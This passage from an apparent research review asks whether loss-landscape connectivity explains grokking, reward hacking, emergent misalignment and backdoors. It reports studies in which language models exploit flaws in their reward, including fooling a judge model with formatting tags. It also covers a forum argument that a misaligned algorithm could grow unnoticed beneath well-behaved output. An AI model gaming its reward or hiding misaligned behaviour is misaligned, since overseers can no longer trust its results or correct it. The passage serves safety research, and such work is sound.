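However, networks don't need smaller weights to generalize. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, built an optimizer that avoided the delay and found generalizing solutions with large weights. They also estimated how many weight settings exist at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, and found no bottleneck between memorizing and generalizing settings.

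If nothing blocks the path, the delay may simply mean that the weights move slowly. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, tracked a one-layer transformer on a similar arithmetic task. The average distance a layer's weights moved in 20 passes through the data dropped from about 1 to 0.01 within the first hundred passes, and approached 0.0001 by pass 10,000. They then randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the weights' path became too straight, and the network generalized much sooner. Adding large random noise to the weights had a similar effect.

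Noise confined the image classifiers but sped up grokking. The valley model is consistent with both, because noise tends to move the weights toward the widest part of the low-loss set, wherever that is. *How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that memorizing solutions lie in narrow ravines and generalizing ones in wide valleys, so random motion eventually carries the weights into a valley. This can't be the only mechanism, since grokking also occurs without batch noise.

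A delayed jump in test performance doesn't prove that the weights followed a low-loss path. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes linear networks deliberately trapped by a penalty on large weights. They escaped only when noise carried them over a barrier, and the wait grew exponentially with the barrier's height relative to the noise. Test error then dropped suddenly, although these networks had never memorized their data.

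### Was a memorizing network ever joined to a generalizing one?

Tian and colleagues explain grokking with two low-loss sets, one for the training sums and one for the held-out sums. "Misalignment" in their title means the two sets only partly overlap. A network that memorizes lies only in the first set, and it generalizes once it is in the overlap. Grokking occurs when training moves through the first set and enters the overlap late.

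To support this picture, they used their stepwise path-finding method on independently trained networks. In ten repetitions on modular addition, the loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy stayed above 99.85%. They conjecture that all solutions with loss below this threshold form one component.

These paths don't join a memorizing network to a generalizing one. According to the paper's appendix, Tian and colleagues measured the loss on all 9,409 sums, so the networks at both ends, and every network measured in between, got almost all of the sums right. They also connected two networks on the training part of a harder task, x^y modulo 97, but that experiment didn't pair a network known to memorize with one known to generalize either.

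The grokking run partly fills the gap. Its weights move from a memorizing network to a generalizing one, and the training loss along the way is mostly at or below 0.002, with occasional spikes. If the threshold is above the highest spike, the two networks are therefore in one connected component of the low-loss set for the training sums, provided the loss doesn't rise above the threshold between one step's weights and the next. At a threshold of 0.0015, the network at pass 1,000 isn't yet in the set.

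A memorizing network that later groks is connected by a low-loss path to the generalizing network it becomes. The measured paths suggest that it is also connected, through that network, to other generalizing networks. The evidence doesn't cover memorizing networks that never grok.

### A data split that prevents generalization

Tian and colleagues also prevented grokking without changing the network, the optimizer or the number of training sums. They always put a + b and b + a in the same half of the data, giving halves of 4,705 and 4,704 sums. Accuracy on the held-out half stayed low in all ten runs, even though training could run for up to 150,000 passes through the data.

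Generalizing solutions still exist under this split. A network with a tiny average loss on all 9,409 sums has at most about twice that loss on any half of them, so it also lies in the low-loss set for the new training half. Training didn't reach such a network in these runs, and nobody has shown that a low-loss path leads to one from the memorizing networks that training found.

The amount of information in the training sums may be enough to explain this. Once a network treats a + b and b + a alike, training on both orders gives it no more information than training on one. Tian and colleagues calculated the share of distinct sums that appear in the training data in at least one order.

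| Split | Distinct sums covered | Full generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% for training | 74.7% | yes |
| Random, 45% for training | 69.5% | yes |
| Random, 40% for training | 63.7% | no |
| Half for training, 60% of mirrored pairs kept together | 68.0% | yes |
| Half for training, 70% of mirrored pairs kept together | 64.8% | no |
| Half for training, all mirrored pairs kept together | 50.0% | no |

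In both series, generalization appears somewhere between about 64% and 70% coverage. This is more direct evidence for a data threshold than for a claim about the shape of low-loss sets, which nobody can measure in full.

Tian and colleagues tried an indirect measurement, training networks to lower the loss on one half of a dataset while raising it on the other. This was easy for small tables of x^y, but for the largest, accuracy was close to zero on both halves. They concede that this could mean the two low-loss sets overlap more, or just that the task had become too hard to learn.

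### Do basins correspond to algorithms?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, uses grokking to argue that a network builds its memorizing algorithm and its general algorithm at the same time. The post rejects the common picture in which the network first settles into a basin for memorization, then wanders around the bottom until it stumbles on a way into a second basin, where it has the general algorithm.

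The argument relies on *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which reverse-engineered a network that had learned modular addition. As the post describes the results, the circuits for the general algorithm began to form almost at the start of training and improved gradually. The gradient pointed mostly towards better memorization but also slightly towards the general algorithm. Test loss changed noticeably only when the general algorithm was nearly right.

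In a simple model, gradual changes can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose a network chooses between two answers by adding the scores from a lookup table and a rule. On training examples, the table favors the right answer by m points and the rule by g points, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−(m+g))). On new examples, the rule still favors the right answer by g points, but the table favors a random answer by m points. If m falls steadily from 8 to 0 while g rises at the same rate from 0 to 8, the training loss stays at about 0.0003. Accuracy on new examples stays at 50% until g exceeds m, then jumps to 100%.

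The post applies this to AI alignment, speculating that a misaligned algorithm with a lower loss could build up in a network while a well-behaved one still produces most of the output, and that researchers using interpretability tools might mistake it for noise. Developers who hope to give well-behaved algorithms such wide basins that training ends up in one and stays there could therefore be disappointed. The post also notes that the grokking networks, unlike large language models, have far more weights than their task needs.

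One commenter replied that a network can't be in two basins at once. In the commenter's view, a network becomes a different algorithm at a different point in weight space every time it adds or removes a piece of circuitry, so a grokking run passes through dozens of basins or more. The commenter is using a strict definition, under which two points share a basin only if internal symmetries turn one into the other, so that they have the same intermediate representations as well as the same outputs.

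Under that definition, each basin corresponds to one algorithm, but its boundaries need not stop training from crossing them. In the lookup-table model, every mixture of table and rule would count as a separate basin, and the training loss never rises between them. The commenter is right that each mixture has its own location, but training can still move gradually from one algorithm to another, as the post says.

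Another commenter pointed out that the experiments linking barriers to strategies tested straight lines, which training need not follow. Interpolating between weights saved before and after a network groks would test whether averages of the two have low loss, which is one sense of sharing a basin. Even if that line crossed a barrier, training would already have gone around or over it to reach the later weights.

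## Do intended and loophole solutions form one region?

The results so far can support two opposite arguments about loopholes. The one-region argument is pessimistic:

1. Low-loss solutions are connected.
2. The intended solution and the loophole solution both have low loss.
3. Training can therefore drift from the intended solution to the loophole.

The separate-basins argument is optimistic:

1. Barriers divide solutions that use different strategies.
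2. A barrier keeps training on the side where it started.
3. A network that starts out with the intended strategy therefore keeps it.

Both arguments leave out which of the two solutions fits the training data better, and that may matter more than whether a loss barrier separates them.

### Is there a path, and would training follow it?

There is good evidence that low-loss solutions are connected in small networks. Tian and colleagues found low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers, and Yao and colleagues found them between image generators. Those networks all came from ordinary training, so the curves that Lubana and colleagues found between networks with and without a planted cue are more relevant here. Some narrow networks are exceptions. In one with two hidden neurons, AdamW and Muon reach solutions in different low-loss components.

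Whether both solutions have low loss depends on the dataset. If "low loss" means that the loss on each example is below the threshold, adding training examples can only remove weight settings from the low-loss set.

In the two-weight model of shape and background, the exact solutions form the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Adding a single photograph whose background indicates the wrong class leaves only the solution (1, 0), which uses shape alone.

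Even if both premises hold, a path only makes drift possible, and we can't predict from connectivity alone how fast a network will drift or where it will end up. Without such a photograph, the gradient of the loss is zero everywhere on that line, so a network at (1, 0) would stay there unless something else moved it. Weak weight decay would pull it to (½, ½), where shape and background count equally, but not on to the pure loophole at (0, 1). In larger networks, noise can confine training to one end of a path, though some networks move a long way along one during grokking.

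### Do barriers keep a network where it started?

The evidence that barriers divide strategies comes mainly from the BERT clusters and the planted-cue experiments. But barriers also separate networks that do the same thing. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers trained on one number theory task, all about 99% accurate and functionally equivalent. Without matching, all 1,225 pairs had a barrier. Accuracy at the worst point on the line averaged 44% and ranged from 11% to 82% across pairs. Conversely, the two-weight model has different strategies with no barrier between them.

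One problem with the second premise, that barriers trap training, is that measured barriers mostly lie on straight lines between solutions, and training can go around them. Fine-tuning could also take language models through repeated cycles of emergent misalignment and realignment, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

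These cycles are only limited evidence against trapping. The behavior was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and some of the misalignment may reflect those properties rather than a lasting change in the model. The researchers also switched datasets between the phases of each cycle. This changed the loss, so it could have removed a barrier that would have trapped the network if training had continued on the same dataset.

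### When the loophole fits better

If the intended and loophole solutions fit equally well, they have the same loss. But the loophole may fit better, for example when exploiting a bug gives a higher reward.

Suppose a label y is 1 or −1, and a network sees two features that also take these values. The cue c always equals the label. The intended feature s equals it 90% of the time. The network's output is

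f = w·s + (1−w)·c,

so w = 1 is the intended solution and w = 0 is the loophole. In 90% of the examples, both features equal y, and the output is correct for any w. In the other 10%, s = −y and c = y, so the output is (1−2w)y. It misses the label by 2w, giving a squared error of 4w². The average loss is therefore

L = 0.1 × 4w² = 0.4w².

This falls steadily from 0.4 at the intended end to 0 at the loophole end. The table shows the results along the path if the sign of the output decides the class.

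| w | Training loss | Training accuracy | Accuracy when the cue is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intended) | 0.4 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.144 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.064 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 (loophole) | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The network improves or stays the same on every training measure, but its performance on data with a misleading cue collapses as soon as w drops below ½.

Whether this line has a "barrier" depends on the definition. Entezari and colleagues subtract the interpolated loss of the ends, 0.4w, from the loss on the line, 0.4w², which is never higher, so the barrier is zero. Frankle and colleagues subtract the average loss of the ends, 0.2, from the highest loss on the line, 0.4, so the barrier is 0.2. But this barrier would not stop a network at the intended end from moving to the loophole, because the loss only falls in that direction, while returning would require climbing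 the full 0.4.

Gradient descent follows this line even if the two features have independent weights. At the intended solution, where the weights on s and c are (1, 0), the gradient is (0.4, −0.4). Descent moves in the opposite direction, straight towards (0, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.96, and w falls below ½ after 17 steps.

A smaller advantage for the loophole slows this down but doesn't stop it. If the intended feature disagrees with the label in a fraction q of the examples, the loss is 4qw². With q = 0.1%, the same change takes about 1,700 steps. The slope disappears only when q is exactly zero, where the two solutions fit equally well.

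Even without a barrier, developers can keep a network near its starting point by adding a penalty for moving away. With a penalty of β(1−w)², the lowest total loss is at w = β/(β + 0.4), so the intended feature stays dominant only if β is above 0.4. In reinforcement learning, many developers use a similar penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

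### Why a good start can last without a barrier

Reward can reinforce a loophole only after the model has tried it. Suppose a model exploits a loophole with probability p and otherwise solves the task as intended, and that the loophole earns Δ more reward on average. The expected reward is then a constant plus pΔ, so it rises steadily as p goes from 0 (the intended solution) to 1 (the loophole).

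If p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a score that training adjusts, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to z is

p(1−p)Δ.

When p is tiny, so is this gradient. If training follows the gradient exactly in very small steps, the time to reach p = ½ is roughly proportional to 1/p, so starting from p = 0.01% takes about a hundred times as long as starting from 1%. If training instead estimates the gradient from sampled answers, the model may never find the flaw. If p stays at one in a million, 100,000 answers have a 90% chance of containing no exploit.

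The separate-basins argument may explain a result in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on example answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning. When they removed all examples of hacking from the fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. The good start persisted, as the argument predicts. But the researchers did not test for a barrier between the intended and loophole solutions, and a low chance of the model trying the exploit would be enough to explain the result.

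A good starting point protects less against hacking when the training recipe changes. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same initial model began to hack at very different times depending on the order of the tasks, the number of sampled answers and the learning rate. A higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean that hacking became dominant sooner. A model that hardly hacked at first could discover an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it.

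### Neuron order and arguments from volume

Another possible reason to expect the intended solution is that it might take up more room in weight space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the general idea that solutions that generalize well occupy much more of the low-loss set than those that don't, and that training is therefore more likely to find one that generalizes well.

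Minima can differ enormously in volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a minimum twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume, or about 10^301 times for 1,000 directions. In earlier experiments, training on data with some incorrect labels led to minima with much smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

The evidence from random sampling is mixed. In one earlier set of experiments, researchers drew weights at random until the networks fit the training data, and these networks generalized poorly. Estimates of volume by another method, however, supported the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains the disagreement. They found that in binary networks, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the amount of data grew.

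These experiments measure generalization on ordinary test data. A loophole solution also does well on such data as long as its cue still predicts the label. The volume hypothesis could therefore be correct even if intended solutions don't occupy more volume than loophole solutions.

Permutations don't settle the question either, because reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change whether its solution is intended or a loophole.

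To compare their volumes, suppose we draw weights from a distribution that treats all neurons in a layer alike, as the usual ones do. Now consider only networks whose neurons are in a standard order, such as from the smallest bias to the largest. Almost every network has exactly one reordered copy of this kind, so

P(intended) / P(loophole) = [M · P(intended, sorted)] / [M · P(loophole, sorted)].

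M cancels, so the ratio is the same as if neurons had a fixed order. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) similarly shows that averaging a distribution of weights over all reorderings leaves the distribution of functions unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) measures the size of a function's basin of attraction by the probability that training from random weights finds that function. Since training is equally likely to reach any reordered copy of a solution, reordering multiplies the number of ways to reach intended and loophole solutions by the same factor.

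Even a correct count of basins can mislead about which solution is more common, because a solution with more basins can occupy less volume. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and the intended strategy needs ten different neurons while the loophole needs two. Unused neurons have outgoing weights of zero. There are 100 × 99 × … × 91 ≈ 6 × 10^19 ways to place the intended strategy's neurons but only 9,900 ways to place the loophole's. However, an unused neuron can have any incoming weights, and the loophole leaves 98 neurons unused instead of 90. That extra freedom may give the loophole the larger volume.

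*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) points out that nearly identical neurons reduce the number of distinct copies, because swapping those neurons changes almost nothing. The number of separate regions also depends on which copies are connected. If spare neurons join all the copies into a single set, as in Şimşek and colleagues' theorem, there is only one region, but this does not determine its volume.

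When a model is fine-tuned from one checkpoint, training is unlikely to reach a reordered copy, so the volume of all weight space matters little. It would be more relevant to compare the volume near a fine-tuned model that learned the intended solution with the volume near one that learned the loophole. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a method that could be used for this comparison. It estimates how much of the weight space around a trained network has low loss or behaves the same way.

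### Evidence from emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws. Models they fine-tuned on secure answers to the same prompts did not become broadly misaligned.

In the insecure-code test described earlier, Chen and colleagues compared the directions of training gradients from these two datasets. The model stayed safe over a much shorter distance in the insecure direction, but it kept its general knowledge about equally far in both. They conclude that insecure-code training can take a model out of its safety basin while leaving it in its capability basin.

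This doesn't test either argument about loopholes. Both lines through weight space start at the original model and follow a gradient, so neither connects two trained solutions. The secure and insecure datasets also require different answers to the same prompts, so the two fine-tuned models solve different tasks rather than using two strategies for the same task.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for different solutions to one task. A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, which might have moved the model into another minimum. They then searched for pairs of runs where the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned on general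 questions.

With only 24 questions, the largest such difference was about 16 or 17 points out of 100. This was probably mostly noise, because it shrank as they used more questions:

| Questions | Number | Largest difference in alignment | Largest difference in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
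| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Runs with lower training loss mostly produced worse behavior. On the 320 questions about harm, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84. This resembles the 0.4w² example, in which the strategy gradually gets worse as the fit improves, but a correlation across runs doesn't show the shape of the loss between their solutions.

The search found no clearly distinct minima, but it doesn't prove there is only one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may have ended in different minima that all cause misalignment. They didn't measure loss barriers, and they trained only small added modules rather than all the weights.

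Misalignment may not require moving far from the original model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations. Adding activity along those directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment, which increased with the amount of activity added. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect.

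Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is much like changing a bias, so it gives a gradual path from the original weights to misaligned behavior. The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuning loss stays low along that path.

### How weights move during reward hacking

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compared the weight changes in a reward-hacking run and a clean run. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 24,379 math problems in a setting where the model could earn the reward through a loophole. They then measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

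With ordinary reinforcement learning, the flawed reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The model first improved at the intended task, raising the true reward to 0.505, but it still went on to exploit the loophole, and the true reward fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

To measure how the direction of training changed, they split each weight matrix's total change into components and took the strongest. They compared this component's output direction at steps 20 and 80, using a score of 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average score was around 0.8 for nearly all types of matrix in the clean run. It was roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, with some layers below 0.1.

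Deng and colleagues found that the strongest direction of change can shift substantially when a model begins to hack. Such a shift can happen where the reward is flat, where it slopes, or where the model's path goes around a barrier. They didn't measure the reward between the clean and hacking models, so their result doesn't show whether the two are connected.

They also tried to keep training on its early course by briefly training the model on clean examples, finding the strongest directions of change, and restricting reinforcement learning to those directions. With five directions, the true reward was 0.529 after two passes through the data, compared with zero for ordinary training. Using only one direction delayed hacking the longest. The restriction makes the loophole harder to reach without creating a barrier.

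Some loopholes may also be sharper than honest solutions, so that small weight changes reduce the reward more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. At a sharp maximum, similar answers are more likely to receive very different rewards. If the true reward changes gradually between similar answers, such large differences mean that the training reward is wrong.

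They therefore added a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards flatter solutions. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned math from the scores of a judge, another language model. Its accuracy started at 37.5% and fell to 1.9% without a penalty. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, and the gradient grew as this hacking began.

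But in Deng and colleagues' math experiment, the same kind of penalty only delayed the collapse. The true reward was 0.39 after one pass and zero after two. The penalty may have been too weak, or that loophole may not have been especially sharp. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward could have flat but incorrect maxima, in which case their penalty could encourage hacking.

### Low-loss paths in tampered networks

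Researchers have tested paths between good and bad solutions more directly in image classifiers with backdoors. A backdoored network behaves normally on ordinary images but outputs a label chosen by an attacker whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch. A backdoored network and one without a backdoor can therefore both have low loss on trigger-free images.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained two backdoored networks on data in which 10% of the images had a trigger and a false label. They then trained a curve between the two networks on a small set of clean images, using Garipov and colleagues' method. Most networks along the curve ignored the trigger. The table compares a network near one end of the curve with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images.

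| Network and data | Clean images used | Accuracy: path | Accuracy: fine-tuning | Backdoor success: path | Backdoor success: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% | 84% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% | 74% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| ResNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 2,500 | 96% | 96% | 2.5% | 14% |
| ResNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 250 | 89% | 89% | 4.3% | 63% |

Before the repair, the backdoor in these networks worked at least 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the starting network was 85% accurate on clean images. The repaired network, a tenth of the way along the curve, was 88% accurate when the repair used 2,500 images. This is good evidence that backdoored and repaired networks can lie in one region of low error on clean data. But on the original poisoned data, the repaired network would have a high loss on the 10% of images with a trigger, and a developer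 who continued training on that data would restore the backdoor.

The same study also connected an ordinary network to one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. The loss on unaltered images had no barrier along the curve between them, but the loss on images altered in this way did.

Changing the networks at the ends of the path didn't always improve the repair. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), using a backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy as the two ends worked no better than using the same backdoored network at both.

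In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied straight lines between backdoored networks and the same networks after repair. They reported an error barrier and concluded that the two kinds of network lie in separate basins. But they counted an error whenever the backdoor failed on an image with a trigger. This error is near 0% for a backdoored network and near 100% for a repaired one, so it has to rise somewhere along the line, even if the loss on clean images stays low throughout.

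Their measurements are more useful for predicting whether a repair will last. They retrained repaired networks for five passes over 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger. For two leading repair methods, the backdoor's success rate returned to about 82% and 85% on average. For networks repaired by the usual methods, the backdoor also began to reappear well before the end of the line from the repaired network to the original.

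Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger worked much better. In one ResNet-18 experiment, the backdoor worked 1.3% of the time after this repair and 2.2% after retraining. On the line between the original and repaired networks, the backdoor reappeared only when the original made up more than 80% of the weighted average. Min and colleagues achieved similar protection without the real trigger. They estimated the trigger and trained the network to resist the backdoor even when its weights moved partway back towards the original.

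These results are for image classifiers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) notes that most backdoor removal methods come from work on classifiers rather than language models. Its method edits a language model's weights to remove a direction linked to the backdoor. That direction overlaps with the one that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so removing it without extra care can make the model less safe.

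### The interpolation nobody has reported

No one seems to have published a direct interpolation between a reward-hacking language model and a clean one fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The studies above measure behavior, sharpness or the direction of weight changes, but not the training reward along the path between two such models.

The closest experiment appears to be in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which fine-tuned two copies of a motion-generation model, one to produce adversarial scenarios and the other realistic ones. Networks on the straight line between them did better than a simple mix of the copies' rewards would predict, so opposed preferences don't have to produce a barrier. But each copy followed its own stated preference, and neither exploited a flaw in a shared reward. The paper's theory also assumes that the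 reward is strongly concave near the two solutions, which is close to assuming that there is no barrier.

For reward hacking, researchers would need to measure both the flawed reward used in training and the true reward without the loophole at each point on the line. If the flawed reward rose steadily from the clean model to the hacking model while the true reward fell, the line would resemble the 0.4w² example. If the flawed reward dipped in between, the straight line would cross a barrier, and the next step would be to search for a curved path around it. It is also unknown how much volume each kind of solution occupies near the shared checkpoint, or whether ordinary training noise would push a model towards one or the other.
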